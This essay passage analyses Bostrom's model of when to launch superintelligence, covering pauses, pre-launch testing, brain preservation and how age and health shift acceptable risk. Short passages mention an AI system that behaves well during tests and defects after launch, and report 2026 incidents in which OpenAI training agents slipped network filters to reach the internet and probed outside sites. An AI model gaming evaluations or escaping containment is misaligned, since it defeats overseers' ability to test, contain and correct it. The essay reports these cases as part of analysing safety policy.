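Since researchers learn fastest from a finished system, Bostrom concludes that it may be best to build one quickly and then pause. He sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth." Suppose that superintelligence is ten years away and safety improves by 5 percent a year until then. If developers could skip the ten years, the best choice in his model would be to build it immediately, pause for 1.3 years and launch at a risk of 26 percent. Taking the full ten years before the same pause would reduce the risk to 16 percent, but too many people would die in the meantime.

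This advice depends on the pause happening. The table gives the expected years under the basic rule for each combination, first with Bostrom's death rate and then with the one that rises from 0.75 percent.

| | No pause | Pause of 1.3 years |
|---|---|---|
| Build it now, Bostrom's death rate | 700 | 1,002 |
| Build it in ten years, Bostrom's death rate | 773 | 900 |
| Build it now, realistic death rate | 700 | 1,025 |
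| Build it in ten years, realistic death rate | 905 | 1,074 |

With Bostrom's death rate, hurrying is the best plan if a pause follows and the worst if it doesn't, so it makes sense only if the chance of a pause is above about 40 percent. With realistic death rates, hurrying is worse even if the pause is guaranteed. People who discount future years at 3 percent and expect life to become twice as good would still want to hurry, but people who value all their years equally should not.

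Another problem with the first half of the slogan is that the model assumes a system built in a rush starts out no more dangerous than one built at today's pace would be if launched at the same moment. Developers who race through Phase 1 might choose less safe designs or have fewer people who understand what they have built.

### Launching when the tests go well

A fixed launch date makes little sense if developers will learn more about the danger as they go. In another of Bostrom's models, the risk at the start of Phase 2 takes one of seven equally likely values, which range from 1 to 99 percent and average 50 percent. Researchers run a test each time their work has cut the risk by another fifth. A system with a 30 percent chance of causing catastrophe fails the test 30 percent of the time.

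By the first test, the average estimate of the risk has fallen to 40 percent. Passing lowers it to about 24 percent, and failing raises it to about 64 percent. The best plan is then to keep working until the estimated risk is low enough to launch, instead of setting a launch date in advance. In the scenario where the system is ready today, the average wait under this policy is 1.4 years if the true starting risk was 1 percent and nearly nine years if it was 99 percent.

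Testing can delay a launch or bring it forward. In that scenario, it lengthens the average wait from 3.9 to about 5 years and lowers the risk at launch from 23 to 21 percent. But if safety progress in the middle years of the pause is 10 percent a year instead of 5, testing shortens the average wait from 6.3 to 4.2 years and slightly raises the risk at launch. People are still better off with testing, because they no longer wait years for a system that was already safe.

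The gains in Bostrom's calculations are small, at most 4 percent, partly because he assumes crude tests that can hardly distinguish a 10 percent risk from a 20 percent one. Real tests could be much better or much worse. A dangerous system that recognized a test and behaved well until after the launch would pass every time and make developers more confident for no good reason. Bostrom also points out that testing is useless if the people in charge are unwilling to act on a bad result.

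### How a pause could go wrong

None of these models includes the difficulty of getting a pause to happen. Bostrom lists many ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm. A pause might come too early, achieve nothing and leave people unwilling to pause again when it would help. Work might move to secret programs or less careful countries, or to the military if the rules exempt national security. Chips and algorithms might keep improving in the meantime, so that AI would advance explosively once the pause ended. Enforcing a ban could require an oppressive system of control, and a short moratorium could become permanent.

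A commenter on Bostrom's forum post replied that most of these describe a failed pause. A real one, the commenter said, would also cover chips and algorithms and would last until people agreed that AI was safe or that the risk was worth taking. The commenter added that governments control nuclear material without global totalitarianism and that large data centers are no harder to control.

The reply answers some items on the list. For instance, Bostrom suggests that a pause could cause a recession, but an economy that grew for centuries without advanced AI can presumably manage without more of it for a while. The reply is less convincing against the danger of secret programs, because people can only attempt a pause, and the attempt might fail. An attempt at "swift to harbor" might fail too, and it goes badly if one part of the plan doesn't happen.

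Bostrom is most favorable to a pause in which a leading company uses up some of its lead over its rivals. Such a pause needs no new government powers and ends by itself when a competitor catches up. A government moratorium could last longer but is more likely to become bureaucratic or permanent. An international ban could stop work from moving abroad, but if it were strictly enforced and lasted too long, there would be nowhere left to develop superintelligence. He also suggests a more modest agreement in which the United States and China suspend large training runs for a fixed time and let inspectors check that their biggest data centers are idle.

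Bostrom estimates that the leading company is currently only a few months ahead. It might be able to pause for 3.6 months without being overtaken, but not for 1.3 years unless its competitors agreed to stop as well.

### The pauses of 2026

A recent incident at OpenAI was a small test of whether companies will stop at all. According to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), an AI agent in a training run on September 20 found a gap in the company's network filters and reached a public chatbot on the live internet. OpenAI had assumed this was impossible and that its monitoring would catch any successful attempt. It stopped the run and paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, as well as their use of tools, until it had confirmed the fix and tried to break the system again.

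Condon (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that this was OpenAI's second halt in three months. The earlier one followed an attack by its agents on the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI said it expected to pause again as AI develops.

OpenAI's pause fits Bostrom's testing model in one respect. The company stopped because of evidence that a safeguard had failed, and it tied the restart to a repair instead of a date. Because OpenAI acted alone, the pause also avoided most of the dangers he lists.

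But this pause was very different from the one in Bostrom's models. OpenAI was repairing the containment of systems still in training, while Bostrom wants researchers to spend months studying a finished system before its release. By stopping evaluation as well as training, the company even suspended some of the study that his pause is meant to allow. A short halt also reduces risk only slightly. Even if the risk fell at 70 percent a year, the rate he assumes for the start of a pause, a month would reduce a 50 percent risk only to about 45 percent.

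Even so, a short halt is easy to justify under his assumptions. About 5 million people would die during a one-month delay to superintelligence. If the risk was 50 percent and fell by only 5 percent a year, the delay would save about 17 million people on average.

A company would find it much harder to pause alone for a year or more, and the US government seems unlikely to impose a pause that long. Condon reported that President Trump had agreed that week with China's president, Xi Jinping, to share information about the dangers of AI. Trump then told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes," because it was far ahead of China and intended to stay there.

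## Cryonics and brain preservation as an alternative to haste

The timing rule assumes that people who die before a launch lose everything it could have given them. Some people try to avoid that loss by paying an organization to preserve their brain or whole body as soon as they are legally dead, in the hope that much better technology will one day revive them. Cryonics, the best-known form of preservation, relies on extreme cold, and some newer methods also use chemicals. Nobody has revived a preserved person. But if revival has a reasonable chance of working, people can expect to lose less by dying before a launch, and developers can justify spending longer making superintelligence safe.

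### How a chance of revival changes the timing

Suppose the woman of 33 dies before the launch. Let c be the chance that, if the launch then succeeds, someone revives her and she gets the same 1,400 years as everyone else. A year of waiting still gives her a year of ordinary life and still reduces the catastrophe risk p. But if she dies during that year, she now loses only a fraction 1 − c of what a launch today would have given her. Waiting pays when

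1 + r × p × 1,400 > m0 × (1 − c) × (1 − p) × 1,400

which rearranges to

p > (m0(1 − c) − m1)/(m0(1 − c) + r)

This is the earlier rule with m0(1 − c) in place of m0. A 30 percent chance of revival therefore affects the decision in the same way as a medical advance that cuts the death rate by 30 percent. If catastrophe risk falls by 5 percent a year, the threshold is

(0.0175 − 0.0007)/(0.0175 + 0.0513) = 0.24

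compared with 0.32 when death is final.

The formula is exact only at the start. As time passes, more people are in storage, and they also benefit from a safer launch, because a catastrophe would destroy them along with everyone else. This lengthens the best wait a little further. The table accounts for this effect and assumes a starting risk of 50 percent.

| Chance of revival | Threshold at the outset | Best wait | Risk at launch | Expected years from today |
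|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32% | 9 years | 32% | 774 |
| 10% | 30% | 11 years | 29% | 795 |
| 30% | 24% | 16 years | 22% | 853 |
| 50% | 18% | 25 years | 14% | 944 |

With the more realistic death rate that starts at 0.75 percent and rises, the best wait was already 17 years. It grows to about 22 years if c is 30 percent and 26 years if c is 50 percent.

### How to preserve a brain

*Structural brain preservation* (2024), by McKenzie, Zeleznikow-Johnston and other advocates of preservation, reviews the main methods. It starts from the idea that long-term memory and personality depend on the physical structure of the brain: its cells, the connections between them and the molecules that control how signals pass. Surgeons sometimes cool patients until all electrical activity in the brain stops, and the patients wake up with their memories intact. A preserved brain therefore doesn't have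 to keep working, as long as its structure survives.

When a brain is frozen without protection, ice crystals tear its cells. Cryonics organizations try to prevent this with vitrification. After legal death, a team pumps gradually increasing concentrations of cryoprotectants, which work like antifreeze, through the blood vessels. They then cool the brain until it becomes a glassy solid and store it in liquid nitrogen. Vitrification changes the brain's molecules very little, and thin slices of rat brain have survived it in excellent condition. But cryoprotectants are toxic, and they shrink the brain by drawing water out of it. Nobody has yet shown that the fine structure of a whole mammalian brain survives the process. Revival would require rewarming the brain without forming ice, repairing the damage and curing whatever killed the patient.

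Aldehyde-stabilized cryopreservation adds a step at the beginning. The team first pumps in glutaraldehyde, a chemical that locks the brain's structure in place by bonding proteins to one another within minutes. A detergent helps the cryoprotectant pass from the blood into the brain, and the team can add it slowly enough to avoid shrinkage before cooling the brain to a glassy state. But glutaraldehyde kills the cells by any present standard.

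Chemical fixation can also be used without deep cooling. A pathologist removes the brain and keeps it in a preservative fluid, ideally at refrigerator temperature. This is cheap and simple, and brain banks have stored tens of thousands of brains this way for research. If the team can't pump the fluid through the blood vessels, the fluid has to soak in from the surface. Reaching twice the depth takes four times as long, so the center of the brain may decay for weeks before the fluid reaches it. Cell structure can last for decades in storage, although some fats may drift or escape.

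Reviving a chemically fixed brain would require molecular machines that could find and cut the bonds the fixative created without harming the natural ones. The alternative is whole brain emulation, which means scanning the brain in enough detail to run a working copy on a computer. McKenzie and colleagues favor offering preservation now, but they concede that the gap between today's technology and either kind of revival "may prove insurmountable."

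### From prize-winning pigs to people

In 2010 the neuroscientist Kenneth Hayworth founded the Brain Preservation Foundation, which offered a prize for preserving a whole mammalian brain well enough that researchers could trace its connections and expect them to last a century. Aldehyde-stabilized cryopreservation won, first with a rabbit brain and then, in 2018, with a pig brain. Hayworth watched the procedure, took samples from random parts of each brain and imaged them in enough detail to follow nerve fibers from one synapse to the next.

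Those animals were under anesthesia when the procedure began, and their hearts were still beating. As far as advocates know, doctors can't legally do this to a person anywhere, even if the patient is about to die and asks for it. They have to wait until the heart stops, after which the brain's blood vessels soon begin to clog. The method's inventor later founded a company called Nectome, and once preserved the brain of a man who had died about 90 minutes earlier. Hayworth looked at images of that brain and did not think anyone could trace its connections.

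Nectome concluded from experiments on rats that it has about twelve minutes after the heart stops to begin preserving a brain. Its new procedure uses a blood thinner before death and depends on medical aid in dying, so that a surgical team can be ready at the bedside. In March 2026 the company published results from a pig brain preserved after the heart had stopped, and the connections in the samples again looked traceable. Hoodline's *Portland Brain Freezing Startup Plots Leap From Pig To People* (2026) reports that Nectome is preparing to offer the procedure to terminally ill people. Its founder claims in *Less Dead* that the method can preserve every synapse in the body. Future Timeline's *Brain cryopreservation takes a notable step forward* (2026) is right to call the prospect of revival "highly speculative", since a well-preserved pig brain shows only that its structure survived.

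Most people who choose cryonics die in much worse conditions. *Honey, I shrunk the brain* describes a man whose brain was short of oxygen for two days before his legal death and then went three hours without blood flow before the cryoprotectant reached it. After four years in storage, samples of his brain had shrunk severely but showed no obvious ice damage. Researchers could still make out synapses and some intact membranes, but the brain was far from traceable.

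### Whether structure is enough

Even a perfectly preserved brain structure might not contain a person's memories. Estimates of the odds that it would used to come mainly from individual enthusiasts. In *How likely is brain preservation to work*, McKenzie (2024) admitted that these estimates had been among the most "hand-wavy" parts of the field, so he and two colleagues asked neuroscientists.

For *What are memories made of?*, Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025) surveyed 312 neuroscientists, 33 from a list of experts on the physical basis of memory and 279 from a list of presenters at a computational neuroscience conference. About 70 percent agreed that long-term memories consist mainly of lasting changes in the connections between neurons and the strength of those connections. They agreed much less on whether a memory could be read from a static brain. 46 percent thought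 it possible in principle and 32 percent did not.

The researchers then asked about a brain preserved by the aldehyde method under ideal conditions. The median respondent gave a 41 percent chance that it would retain enough information to decode at least some long-term memories. Emulation is more demanding, because the copy would have to behave as the original did. The median estimate of the chance that this was possible in theory was 40 percent, rising to 62 percent if scientists had also recorded that brain's activity during life.

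The neuroscientists were far more divided than one would guess from these medians, with answers to the question about decoding clustered around 10 percent and 75 percent. If this were the only uncertainty about revival, the woman's threshold for waiting would be 30 percent on the doubtful group's estimate and 10 percent on the hopeful group's. The memory experts' median was lower than the others', 30 percent against 50, but the difference could be due to chance.

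Only 12 percent of the memory experts and 7 percent of the conference group replied. The invitation mentioned only the neuroscience of memory, which makes it less likely that preservation enthusiasts were overrepresented among those who did. However, all three researchers advocate preservation, and the question assumed a quality of preservation that real cases rarely achieve. The median respondent expected the first human brain emulation around 2125, so without help from superintelligence, a person who died today might be in storage for a century.

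Doctors are more skeptical than neuroscientists. In *Physician estimates of the feasibility of preserving the dying for future revival* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2026), 334 American physicians considered a patient preserved within minutes of cardiac arrest, with tests showing that the synapses were intact. Their median estimate was a 25.5 percent chance that enough memory and personality remained to make revival possible, even in the distant future. Few doctors study how the brain stores memories, so this is weaker evidence than the neuroscientists' answers. The survey is more informative about the law. If a patient who has chosen assisted dying asks for preservation, 44 percent thought doctors should be allowed to begin it before the heart stops, and 29 percent disagreed.

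### Delay, storage and identity

The survey figures are conditional on good preservation, so they are not estimates of c. A sudden death, a distant hospital or a compulsory autopsy could ruin a brain before anyone can preserve it. Nectome's approach avoids most of these problems, but only for people who know they are dying and live where assisted dying is legal.

Storage can fail too. Some of the first cryonics organizations ran out of money or were badly managed, and the bodies in their care thawed and decomposed. One skeptic on LessWrong doubted that storage would survive the upheavals that might come before superintelligence. A brain vitrified without chemical fixation would start to decay if it warmed up, but fixation offers some protection. Nectome kept half of a preserved rat brain at 60°C for twelve hours, and its structure looked almost identical to that of the half kept in a freezer.

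The chance of storage failing also determines how long people already in storage should want everyone else to wait. They have no ordinary years left, so their only reason to hurry is that they might not last. If a fraction f of stored brains is lost each year and r is the yearly rate of safety progress, waiting is better for them as long as the catastrophe risk is above f/(f + r). At the usual rate of safety progress, this threshold is 16 percent if 1 percent of brains are lost each year, and about 2 percent if 0.1 percent are lost. Reliable storage would therefore give the people in it a selfish reason to want great caution.

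The deepest doubt is whether the revived person would be the woman herself. The Brain Preservation Foundation's *Overcoming Objections to Brain Preservation* answers that a self is a pattern of information, so whoever has her pattern is her. The same LessWrong skeptic didn't care about the existence of somebody very similar to him if it didn't include his own first-person view. The patients who wake after their brain activity has stopped show that an interruption alone needn't end a person's existence, but they wake in the same living brain. An emulation would be a new object, and a computer could run two emulations of her at once, which makes it hard to say that both are her.

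Her view on this should influence her choice of method. If survival requires the same brain to live again, vitrification is the better choice because the aldehyde method's chemical fixation would be so difficult to undo, although the evidence that vitrification preserves the brain's structure is weaker. If only the pattern matters, the aldehyde method has much better evidence.

Suppose she signs up and estimates a 50 percent chance of dying where a team can reach her in time, an 80 percent chance that storage lasts, a 40 percent chance that the preserved structure is enough, and an 80 percent chance that someone revives her and the result is her. Multiplying these gives a c of about 13 percent, which lowers her threshold from 32 to 29 percent and lengthens the best wait from nine years to about eleven.

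### Preservation as a substitute for the gamble

Several readers of Bostrom's paper complained in 2026 that it never mentions brain preservation. One called it absurd to recommend launching immediately at a 50 percent risk, with safety improving by 1 percent a year, if superintelligence could probably recover preserved minds. Under the revised rule, this reader is right if c is above about 54 percent. Below that, launching immediately is still the best selfish choice in Bostrom's model.

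Another reader pointed out that the argument for gambling on superintelligence becomes a good argument for cryonics if one replaces the chance of doom with the chance that cryonics fails, and that cryonics doesn't risk murdering everyone. The parallel is good. In Bostrom's simplest model, a 3 percent chance of revival after a successful launch is worth more than all the years the woman has left. She gives up none of those years, because preservation begins only after she dies.

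The two gambles are not equally good for her, though. Suppose the launch comes in 40 years, when steady progress has reduced the risk from 50 to 6 percent, and she dies just before it. Waiting would give her 40 years plus a chance c of being there to benefit, worth 40 + 1,310c years in total. A launch today is worth 700 years, so she would prefer the later date only if c were at least 50 percent. At 13 percent, preservation can't replace a launch in her lifetime, but it gives her a reason to accept a somewhat longer wait and some hope if she dies during it.

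Bostrom agreed that progress in cryonics would favor a later launch. He thought there was "at least a somewhat decent chance" that the technology had been good enough for decades. But hardly anyone uses it, and he saw the social obstacles as formidable. People in storage are also cut off from their society for an unknown length of time, which makes cryonics less appealing.

He is right about the numbers. According to Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues, preservation organizations report several hundred patients worldwide and several thousand people signed up. That is about one person in a million, so the average c for the world's population is practically zero. Price explains part of this. In recent years, the American provider Alcor has charged about $220,000 to preserve a whole body and $80,000 for a head, while the Cryonics Institute has charged from $28,000. QOSHE's *Forget the Full-Body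 Freeze* (2026) reports growing interest in preserving only the brain, which is cheaper, and McKenzie and colleagues think chemical fixation is cheap enough that charities could pay for everyone who wanted it.

One LessWrong commenter interpreted the lack of interest differently, suggesting that few people may take the hope of a vastly longer life seriously, since otherwise more would pay for a small chance of it. But low enrollment is at most weak evidence that people wouldn't value the extra years, because someone could want them and still think cryonics is hopeless, or dread waking up alone among strangers.

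A researcher who had worked on both surveys returned to the argument later in 2026. He found it odd to expect superintelligence to gain almost godlike power over biology yet be unable to restore a well-preserved brain. This is a persuasive reason to think a superintelligence might well invent the technology for revival, but even a superintelligence could not recover memories that have left no trace in the brain. People who are very optimistic about superintelligence should therefore worry less about how revival would work and more about how quickly a team can reach them after death.

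Bostrom also treats the two options unequally. In his paper he asks when superintelligence should ideally arrive, even though nobody can simply choose the date, but in his reply he cites today's enrollment in cryonics as a reason to set preservation aside. A government able to delay superintelligence by a decade could presumably also pay for preservation and let doctors begin it before the heart stops. The woman doesn't need a government or a popular movement to improve her own odds, because she can sign up by herself without risking anyone else's life.

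## How age and health change the risk a person should accept

Preserving a person's brain reduces what they lose by dying before a launch. Their chance of dying before then depends mostly on their age and health, so the timing rule produces very different results for different people.

Under that rule, waiting pays as long as the catastrophe risk is above (m0 − m1)/(m0 + r). Suppose again that the risk falls by 5 percent a year. Someone with 60 years left has a constant mortality hazard of 1/60, or about 1.7 percent a year, and a threshold of

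(0.01667 − 0.00071)/(0.01667 + 0.05129) = 0.23

Someone with ten years left has a hazard of 10 percent a year and a threshold of

(0.1 − 0.0007)/(0.1 + 0.0513) = 0.66

The table adds some other cases and gives the best wait if the risk today is 50 percent.

| Years left | Annual risk of death | Risk threshold | Best wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 1.7% | 23% | 15 years |
| 40 | 2.5% | 32% | 9 years |
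| 20 | 5% | 49% | 6 months |
| 10 | 10% | 66% | None |
| 5 | 20% | 79% | None |

These figures apply equally to a healthy person in their late seventies and to a 40-year-old whose illness leaves them ten years.

### Why the young can wait much longer

Assuming a constant death rate exaggerates the danger of waiting, most of all for the young and healthy. A healthy 25-year-old already has the death rate that Bostrom assumes after a successful launch, so the reduction in her death rate, m0 − m1, is about zero.

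If the catastrophe risk is 50 percent, waiting a year cuts it by 2.5 percentage points, which adds 35 years to her life expectancy. She also gets the year of ordinary life. But she has a 0.07 percent chance of dying during that year and losing the 700 expected years that a launch today would give her, which lowers her life expectancy by about six months.

A 30-year-old shouldn't wait forever, because her risk of death will rise. In an example that is not Bostrom's, her annual risk of death starts at 0.1 percent and doubles every eight years, which gives her about 45 more years on average. The catastrophe risk starts at 50 percent and falls by 5 percent a year. We apply the rule again at each age, as with the population's rising death rate.

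| Years from today | Her annual risk of death | Her threshold | Catastrophe risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10% | 0.5% | 50% |
| 10 | 0.24% | 3% | 30% |
| 20 | 0.57% | 9% | 18% |
| 25 | 0.87% | 13% | 14% |
| 30 | 1.35% | 20% | 11% |

The catastrophe risk drops below her threshold just after year 25, when it is about 14 percent. With a constant hazard and the same 45 years left, she would launch after ten and a half years, at a risk of 29 percent. That would give her about 990 expected years. Waiting 25 years gives her about 1,130, even though she has a 9 percent chance of dying first. For the woman of 33, the best wait grows from nine years to about 23.

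The same mortality curve gives these results at other ages:

| Age today | Annual risk of death | Threshold for launching today | Best wait from a 50% risk | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.1% | 0.5% | 25 years | 14% |
| 40 | 0.2% | 3% | 19 years | 19% |
| 50 | 0.6% | 9% | 13 years | 25% |
| 60 | 1.3% | 20% | 8 years | 33% |
| 70 | 3.2% | 38% | 3 years | 43% |
| 80 | 7.6% | 59% | None | 50% |

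A 30-year-old who can choose the date should wait a couple of years even if the risk today is only 1 percent, although she would gain very little by waiting. People aged about 76 or older should accept a 50 percent risk immediately.

Poor health has the same effect as being older. The risk of death doubles with every eight years of age, so a condition that doubles it at every age gives a 40-year-old the mortality risk of a 48-year-old and shortens the best wait from 19 years to about 15.

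A delay between the launch and the arrival of treatments makes old people more impatient. If treatments come five years after a launch, an 80-year-old has to reach 85 to benefit, and each year the launch is postponed exposes her to another year at the higher death rate of her mid-eighties. Her threshold rises from 59 to about 69 percent. The delay also makes the launch worth less to her, but as long as she has a fair chance of surviving the five years, the launch is still worth far more than the seven or eight years she has left without it.

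### A forecast for people born in 2001

These calculations assume that somebody can choose the date. In 2023 a forum contributor using the name ImmortalityOrDeathByAGI took the date as given and asked what would probably happen to people of different ages. The result was "Immortality or death by AGI", *AKA My Most Likely Reason to Die Young is AI X-Risk*. ("AGI" here means superintelligence.)

The author simulated many possible futures. In each, people die at the rates in US life tables until superintelligence arrives, at a date drawn from forecasts on the website Metaculus, with a median of 2034. It then either kills everyone or doesn't, and an early arrival is more dangerous than a late one. If people survive, there is an 80 percent chance that they eventually solve aging, which takes five years on average. For the author, who was born in 2001 and lives in the United States, the outcomes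 were:

| Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|
| Dies before superintelligence arrives | 10% |
| Dies because of superintelligence | 35% |
| Survives it, but nobody ever solves aging | 11% |
| Survives it, but dies before aging is solved | 1% |
| Lives to see aging solved | 43% |

Someone born around 1990 had a 40 percent chance of living to see aging solved. The author guessed that 60 percent of people with the option of a very long life would take it, which gives someone born around 1990 about a 24 percent chance of living past 1,000. For anyone born after about 1970, the two most likely outcomes were being killed by superintelligence and having the option to live "forever". People born earlier were more likely to die before superintelligence arrived. On the mortality curve used above, someone who was 80 in 2023 had about a three in four chance of dying before 2034.

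These results depend heavily on the author's pessimism about safety and on the early dates assumed for superintelligence. In a milder version, the author tripled the wait for superintelligence, with a median date of 2056, and set the risk at 15 percent in 2023, falling to 1 percent by 2060. Most people's chance of being killed by superintelligence was then only 1 to 4 percent, and the most likely outcomes were dying before it arrived and living to see aging solved.

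Readers disputed several of the inputs. One thought 80 percent was too high, because the people who choose an AI's values might oppose immortality. Another called the five-year average "extremely wild", because experiments on aging require waiting for people to age. A third, in a reply in *All of ImmortalityOrDeathByAGI's Comments + Replies*, thought the 10 percent chance of dying first was too low, because governments or events might slow AI down. That objection matters most here, since a higher chance of dying first strengthens the selfish case for speed.

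The author did not think the model supported accelerating AI development. Acceleration makes people less likely to die before superintelligence arrives but more likely to die from it, and for someone born in 2001 the second risk is much larger. Suppose acceleration halved her 10 percent chance of dying before superintelligence arrives. In the author's main version of the model, superintelligence kills about 39 percent of those who live to see it. If acceleration raised that to just over 42 percent, she would be no more likely to survive than before.

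The author recommended working on AI safety and living healthily, even for the vast majority of purely selfish people. For a selfish person, healthy living is worth much more than safety work. The author estimated that careful habits could raise a young person's chance of surviving until superintelligence by about one percentage point, which adds nearly seven expected years if a long life means 1,400 years. One person's safety work might cut the risk of extinction by a few millionths, which adds only a day or two to that person's expected life. But each millionth also saves about 8,000 living people on average, so the case for safety work is overwhelming for anyone who cares much about others. The author thought accelerating AI made sense only for people who value their own life above everything else combined and would otherwise probably die before superintelligence arrives.

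In the discussion of *AKA My Most Likely Reason to Die Young is AI X-Risk*, the author applied the same reasoning to skiing, which carries about a one-in-a-million chance of death per day. Someone who expects a million good years after superintelligence would lose a year of expected life by skiing for a day, and the author did not value skiing that much. Someone who expects 1,400 years would lose about 12 hours, and many skiers would think the day was worth that.

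### Old against young, and poor against rich

Bostrom accepts that groups have conflicting interests. He writes that people who are "old, sick, poor, downtrodden, miserable" should prefer earlier launch dates than comfortable and secure people. People who are more impatient, or whose additional years lose value more slowly, should also prefer earlier dates.

If the risk today is 50 percent, launching now gives everyone 700 expected years. Waiting 25 years raises this to about 1,130 for a 30-year-old but cuts it to about nine for an 80-year-old, who would almost certainly be dead by then. No launch date therefore suits both, although brain preservation would narrow the gap a little. A 30 percent chance of revival would lower the 80-year-old's threshold from 59 to about 50 percent.

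Bostrom's claim about the poor is less secure. He argues that they have less to lose and more to gain because a successful launch would improve their lives most. But for people who value all their years equally, the quality of the new life hardly affects the best launch date. With 40 years left, the threshold is 32 percent if life stays equally good and 33 percent if it becomes ten times as good. Poverty makes much difference only for people who discount the future. At a discount rate of 3 percent a year and a starting risk of 50 percent, someone whose life would become twice as good should wait about six years, while someone whose life would become ten times as good should wait about six months.

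Bostrom also argues that the poor can expect to die sooner. Life expectancy at birth differs by more than 25 years between the richest and poorest countries. The gap in average remaining years is much smaller, because poor countries have younger populations, but he notes that it doesn't close. For timing, though, the number of people who will die during the wait matters more than the total number of years they have left. A poor country with a young population can have a lower annual death rate than a rich one, as Uganda does compared with Japan. So although a poor person should be in more of a hurry than a rich person of the same age, the same isn't necessarily true of a poor country compared with a rich one.

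### Priority to the worse off

So far each person's years have counted equally. Prioritarians hold that a benefit matters more if it goes to someone who is badly off. Bostrom argues that this favors an earlier launch, because the old and the sick are badly off and can't wait for better odds.

If people who are badly off get extra weight, the best time to launch AI depends partly on how length of life affects who counts as badly off. If having few years left is a misfortune, old people get extra weight and the launch should come sooner. The young get it instead if the misfortune is having lived only a few years. Bostrom rejects this second view with an example in which a ten-year-old and a 20-year-old have a genetic disease that will kill each of them at 30, and a single dose of medicine would let one of them live to 50. He finds it implausible that the ten-year-old has the stronger claim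 just for having lived less.

Bostrom prefers to compare the total length of each life, which treats these two patients equally. In rich countries, people now around 80 will probably have the shortest total lives, because centenarians have already lived longer than that and the young will benefit from decades of medical progress. The old therefore still get more weight than the young, although he is unsure how this applies in poor countries, where many children die.

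One might instead think that a life is complete at about 70, so that dying earlier is bad but living longer adds little. This view would favor a much later launch, because the old would have almost nothing to gain from a launch and the young could lose the years they need to complete their lives. Bostrom replies that people may undervalue life after 70 because they associate it with illness and loneliness, which a successful launch is supposed to remove. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two-thirds of whom would give up at most one month of a remaining year to spend the rest of it in excellent health. This is good evidence that people that old value being alive, but we can't infer from it how much they would value a second century.

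A larger problem with the prioritarian argument is that Bostrom judges who is badly off by how people would fare without superintelligence. A failed launch would leave some people far worse off than any of the old. A ten-year-old girl who died in one would have had ten years of life, while an 80-year-old man who died waiting for a safer launch would have had at least 80. Someone who gives priority to the people whose lives turn out shortest has a strong reason to make the launch safer first, even if the delay is worse for the old man.

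### Children and parents

Few people care only about their own lifespan. In the LessWrong discussion of Bostrom's paper, DaystarEld said that it was written from the standpoint of a "60+ year old with cancer and no family". Another reader asked what parent would shorten their children's lives.

Bostrom expects concern for family to be "roughly a wash", because grandparents who want a slower timetable may have grandchildren who want a faster one for the grandparents' sake. He thinks concern for friends is harder to predict, because the very old have outlived many of their friends and the very young have not made many yet.

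With the earlier mortality curve and a starting risk of 50 percent, a parent of 60 thinking only of themselves would wait eight years, and a child of 30 doing the same would wait 25. If each cares about the other's years as much as their own, both want to wait about 13 years, so the parent becomes more cautious and the child less so, as Bostrom expects. But if there are two children of 30 and all three people count equally, the best wait is about 16 years. It is also longer if parents love their children more than their children love them. The effects of love within families may cancel out over a whole population, but an old person with several descendants should be much more cautious than the table by age suggests.

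Häggström objects that Bostrom counts only concern for people alive today. Many grandparents also hope for great-grandchildren who haven't been conceived yet and so can't return the concern by wanting superintelligence sooner. Including this concern can only lengthen the wait, except for people who think delay itself threatens humanity's survival.

### What older people want

Recent surveys do not show older Americans to be keener on fast AI than younger ones, though they should be if people followed their narrow self-interest as Bostrom describes it. In May, YouGov (2026) found that 79 percent of people aged 65 and over thought AI development was moving too fast, compared with 64 percent of those under 30. Only 2 percent of all adults thought it was moving too slowly. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), based on a February survey of 5,119 adults, found hardly any difference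 by age, with 61 to 65 percent of every age group saying AI was advancing too quickly.

An older poll shows a wider gap. AURN News' *Most Americans Say AI Is Advancing Too Quickly* (2025) reported that 91 percent of baby boomers wanted companies to "take AI creation slowly and get it right the first time", compared with 63 percent of millennials and 74 percent of Generation Z. The wording invites agreement, since few people want companies to get it wrong, but that applies to every generation and so is unlikely to explain the gap.

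Older people are less likely than young adults to expect AI to affect them badly. Pew Research Center found that 28 percent of people aged 65 and over expected this over the next 20 years, compared with 37 percent of those under 30. Another 29 percent of the older group weren't sure, and only 17 percent expected AI to be good for them.

Bostrom anticipated that the preferences people state might not match their narrow self-interest. People may disagree with him about the risk or the benefits, care about their grandchildren or future generations, misjudge their own interests, or give the answer that sounds respectable. One LessWrong reader's simpler explanation was that most people have no interest in living for centuries.

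The surveys don't show which of these explanations is right, because none of these questions mentioned longer life. Someone who says AI is moving too fast may be thinking of jobs or chatbots. Among people aged 65 and over, Pew found that only 23 percent used chatbots and 20 percent had heard a lot about them. AARP's *Navigating the World of AI* found that 63 percent of Americans over 50 were interested in using AI to monitor their health, but that doesn't show they hope it will cure aging.

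The surveys also don't support the idea that poor people want AI developed faster. YouGov found that 56 percent of people with family incomes under $50,000 were somewhat or very worried that AI would replace jobs they rely on, compared with 47 percent of people with higher incomes. Bostrom's argument that the poor have less to lose is less convincing to someone who expects to lose a job long before any treatment for aging arrives.

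## Whether older leaders and executives take greater risks

A few executives and heads of government will have far more say than the public over when to launch superintelligence, and there are two opposite predictions about how age affects their choices. One is that elderly leaders should be the most cautious, because people become less willing to take risks as they get older. The other is that they should be the keenest to gamble on a much longer life, because that gamble is worth most to people with the least time left.

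Both could be partly right, because a person's general taste for risk is separate from what a particular gamble offers. Suppose a 40-year-old with 36 years left values additional years by the power function with an exponent of 0.74. If she can only launch now, for a life of 1,400 years, or never launch, she should accept a risk of up to 93 percent. An 80-year-old with seven and a half years left and the same exponent should accept up to 98 percent. But if aging lowered the exponent to about 0.52, the two would accept the same risk. The Dutch cancer patients' exponents differed from one another by much more than this drop, so growing caution with age could cancel out the greater value of a longer life to the old.

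### Attitudes to risk over a lifetime

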